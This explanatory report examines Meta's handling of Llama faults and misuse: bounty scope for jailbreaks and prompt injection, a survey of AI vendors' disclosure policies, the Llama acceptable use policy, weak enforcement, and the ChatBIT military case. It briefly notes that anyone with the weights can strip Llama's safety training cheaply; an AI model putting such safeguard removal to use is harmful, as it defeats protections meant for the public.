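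Anthropic was testing new safeguards that it could strengthen on its own servers after someone broke them. If Meta paid for a jailbreak of a downloaded Llama model, it could improve only later versions and optional filters. That is a practical reason to treat Llama differently, but it doesn't justify leaving jailbreaks of the Meta AI chatbot out of the bounty, because Meta controls the chatbot directly.

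Meta's separation of security bugs from bad outputs is common in the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, searched company websites, bounty platforms and the web for the disclosure policies of 264 companies drawn from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%) and collected 168 policy documents from the rest. Only 48 companies (18%) explicitly mentioned AI issues.

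The researchers then recorded which kinds of fault companies accepted:

| Type of fault | Share treating it as in scope |
|---|---|
| Faults described in traditional security terms | 90% |
| Model extraction, or copying a model through its responses | 90% |
| Adversarial examples, or inputs designed to cause mistakes | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
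| Hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact | 17% |

These can't be shares of all 264 companies, since so few mentioned AI. They are more useful for comparing types of fault than for estimating how many companies would accept a given report. People may also be able to report a fault outside a bounty's scope elsewhere, because many companies, including Meta, ask people to report AI problems through a separate channel.

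Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of 1,130 AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved content safety, whereas companies' policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. They concluded that bounty policies had lagged behind both real incidents and academic research. Meta's bounty has the same weakness, so its output form and in-app reports are important even though they are outside the paid programme.

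## Reporting a forbidden use of Llama

The email address in Meta's 2023 statement, LlamaUseReport@meta.com, was for reporting forbidden or unlicensed uses of Llama, not faults in it. In such cases the model may be working as designed, for example when a fraudster uses it to write convincing messages. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still listed the address.

### What Meta forbids

The Llama 2 policy has four groups of forbidden uses:

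- breaking the law or violating other people's rights, which includes terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, discrimination in jobs or housing, and writing malware
- activities that risk death or injury, such as military and nuclear uses, espionage, weapons, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure
- deceiving people, for instance through fraud, disinformation, fake reviews or passing off Llama's output as human work
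- failing to tell users about the known dangers of an AI system

Some of these bans affect ordinary businesses. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants Llama to help manage a city's grid. This use would breach the policy, but a company that runs critical infrastructure may use Llama for other work.

Using Llama can breach its licence without harming the public. For example, a company needs a separate licence from Meta if its products already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out. The Llama 2 licence also forbids using the model's output to improve other language models, a rule Meta relaxed from Llama 3.1 onwards. Complaints about a competitor's training data could therefore go to the same inbox as warnings about terrorism.

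Meta also makes case-by-case exceptions for researchers, government agencies and others who ask permission for a forbidden use. So someone who sees a military contractor using Llama can't tell from the policy alone whether Meta has approved that use.

The policy forms part of the Llama 2 licence, so breaking it is a breach of contract. Meta may then end the licence, and if it does, the user must delete Llama and stop using it. Any dispute goes to the courts of California. But the licence doesn't require users to report what they do with the model, and it gives Meta no right to inspect their computers.

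### How enforcement can fail

To stop a forbidden use, Meta has to learn of it, identify the user, end the licence and get the copies or services removed. Each step is harder when the model runs on someone else's computer.

Meta can't see what people type into a downloaded copy of Llama or what the model answers, unless someone sends Meta the text or publishes it. Meta disclosed in 2024 that developers who download Llama 2 send it no usage data. It therefore depends on outside reports, which helps explain why it answered the UK government's question about monitoring misuse with "See response above."

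Outsiders often can't tell that Llama was involved either. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* (November 2024) that the security firm CrowdStrike suspected hackers of using Llama 2 against a North American financial company in 2023. If professional investigators can only suspect it, the victim of a scam email has little chance of knowing which model wrote it. Meta is more likely to hear about uses that people advertise or publish, or that a colleague or customer recognises.

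A user is easiest to identify if they downloaded Llama from Meta and gave real contact details. However, the licence allows people to pass on copies of Llama as long as they include the licence text, and the recipients may never have had any contact with Meta.

Meta can easily end a user's licence once it has found a breach and knows whom to notify. A company that fears a lawsuit may well stop using the model, but a criminal can ignore the notice and keep running it. Meta could sue, though a Californian judgment may be hard to enforce against someone in another country.

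To get a copy or service removed, Meta usually needs help from whoever hosts it. It had some success getting such help before Llama 2. On 20 March 2023, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of one original. Copyright notices can be challenged, and later that month one repository owner argued that the material hadn't infringed Meta's rights. Such notices also don't remove files from private computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can at least ban a user from the models on their own servers, as Transformer pointed out, though the user may try to return under another name.

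Because the policy is hard to enforce, it matters whether the model itself resists forbidden uses. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) noted that the risks Meta tried to reduce when training Llama 2 closely matched those covered by its policy. This training probably stops some casual misuse. But anyone with the weights can undo it with further training, and Hashim cited a study that put the cost of doing so for Llama 2 at $200.

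### Evidence of enforcement

Hashim asked Meta how it enforced Llama's terms and how often. Meta didn't reply, and he found no public case of enforcement. Meta used the GitHub notice to restrict distribution of its material, not to stop a forbidden use such as fraud or weapons development. Meta may have written to users privately, so the lack of public cases doesn't prove that it never acted.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same limitation, because it measures only what companies disclose. Llama 2 earned no point for enforcement in the May 2024 edition. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM gave Meta zero on two indicators, one for how it enforces the policy and one for how often it does so. Meta would have scored the same even if it had privately ended a hundred licences, while a company could earn both points by stating that it doesn't enforce its policy at all.

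Meta also scored zero on an indicator for reporting misuse. To earn that point, a developer must explain how to submit a report, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it will disclose the results. Meta's email address meets only the first requirement.

In at least one reported case since Hashim's inquiry, a free software project removed its modified Llama models after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to the technology site Techyon. No licence termination for a forbidden use has become public.

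### The ChatBIT case

On 1 November 2024, Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024). It described ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military intelligence. Six Chinese researchers had built it, some of them at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

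The researchers, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), had described their work in a Chinese defence journal in June, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. They wanted a model that would make fewer things up when handling intelligence from public sources. They further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records they had collected online.

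Zhang and colleagues then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. They concluded that ChatBIT was more accurate and reliable, but an answer can share many words with the reference and still get an important fact wrong. Pomfret and Pang couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do. The researchers hadn't specified whether anyone had put it into service, but they said they would explore using it for strategic planning and command decisions.

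#### Which version of Llama it used

ChatBIT was most likely built on the first LLaMA, not Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues called their base model "LLaMA-13B", the first generation's name. News coverage was less clear. In one copy of the Reuters story, the model is "Llama 2 13B", with a release date of February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. In another copy, Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024), it is "an earlier Llama 2 13B". Cheung (2024) also linked the base model to Llama 2 in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, but cited Meta's paper on the first LLaMA.

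The version matters because the two models had different terms. Meta gave out the first LLaMA case by case, for non-commercial research. The *LLaMA License Agreement* itself banned military purposes, and it ended automatically if the user broke any term. If the researchers had ever held a valid licence, they would have lost it, though this had no practical effect on the copy they were using.

The case would still have fit the reporting address, which covers "unlicensed uses of Llama", not just Llama 2. The case is weaker evidence about the Llama 2 policy, but Cheung also described military research that used Llama 2. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, used it to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. Their method raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25–31%. A team at an institute of the arms maker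 Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces.

#### What Meta said and did

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta added that it took measures to prevent misuse. A spokesperson called the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

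Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much the researchers had achieved with 100,000 records, when most models learn from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Her doubts about ChatBIT's abilities were reasonable, but the comparison was misleading because the researchers were adapting a model that Meta had already trained on about a trillion tokens. Adapting a model takes far less data than training one from scratch.

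Neither Meta's replies to Reuters nor later coverage mentions any action against the researchers, such as a legal notice or a lawsuit. Days after the story, Meta announced that it would let the US military use Llama. Fortune's view (2024) was that Meta couldn't have arranged so many partnerships in a couple of days, but that the kind of criticism the story had provoked partly motivated the announcement. The chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee cited the case as a reason for export controls on AI.

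In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used open models, including foreign ones, to develop intelligence tools. In July 2025, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing Meta's ban on military use as a challenge.

#### How the case came to light

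The public learned of ChatBIT from a Reuters story and from Cheung's research, which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published the same day. Both relied on papers the Chinese researchers had published themselves. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone had used Meta's reporting address, although someone could have reported it privately.

ChatBIT's developers published what they had done, along with their names and employers, more than four months before the Reuters story, which made two of the steps in enforcement unusually easy. Meta could have found the paper by searching Chinese journals for mentions of Llama, without access to anyone's computer. Such a search would miss people who hide their use of Llama, but it would make Meta less dependent on reports from others.

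### What a published record could contain

Meta describes its licence as balancing open access with protections that help "address potential misuse". Outsiders would find it easier to judge those protections if Meta published a record of how it used them. Stanford CRFM's example of a disclosure that would earn a point is a quarterly report that counts violations by type of forbidden use and lists the actions taken. For Llama, a useful record could include:

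- how many reports arrived by email, and how many cases Meta found through the press or its own searches
- how many of them Meta confirmed, by type of use and version of Llama
- how often it sent a warning, ended a licence, asked a host to remove something or alerted the authorities
- how long it took to act
- how often it couldn't identify the user or get the copy removed

GitHub already publishes takedown notices with private details removed, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, publishes those it receives. These collections show what Meta asked each site to remove, but they leave out reports that Meta rejected and cases with no host to ask. An entry for ChatBIT could have stated when Meta first learned of the tool and whether it contacted the institutes involved.
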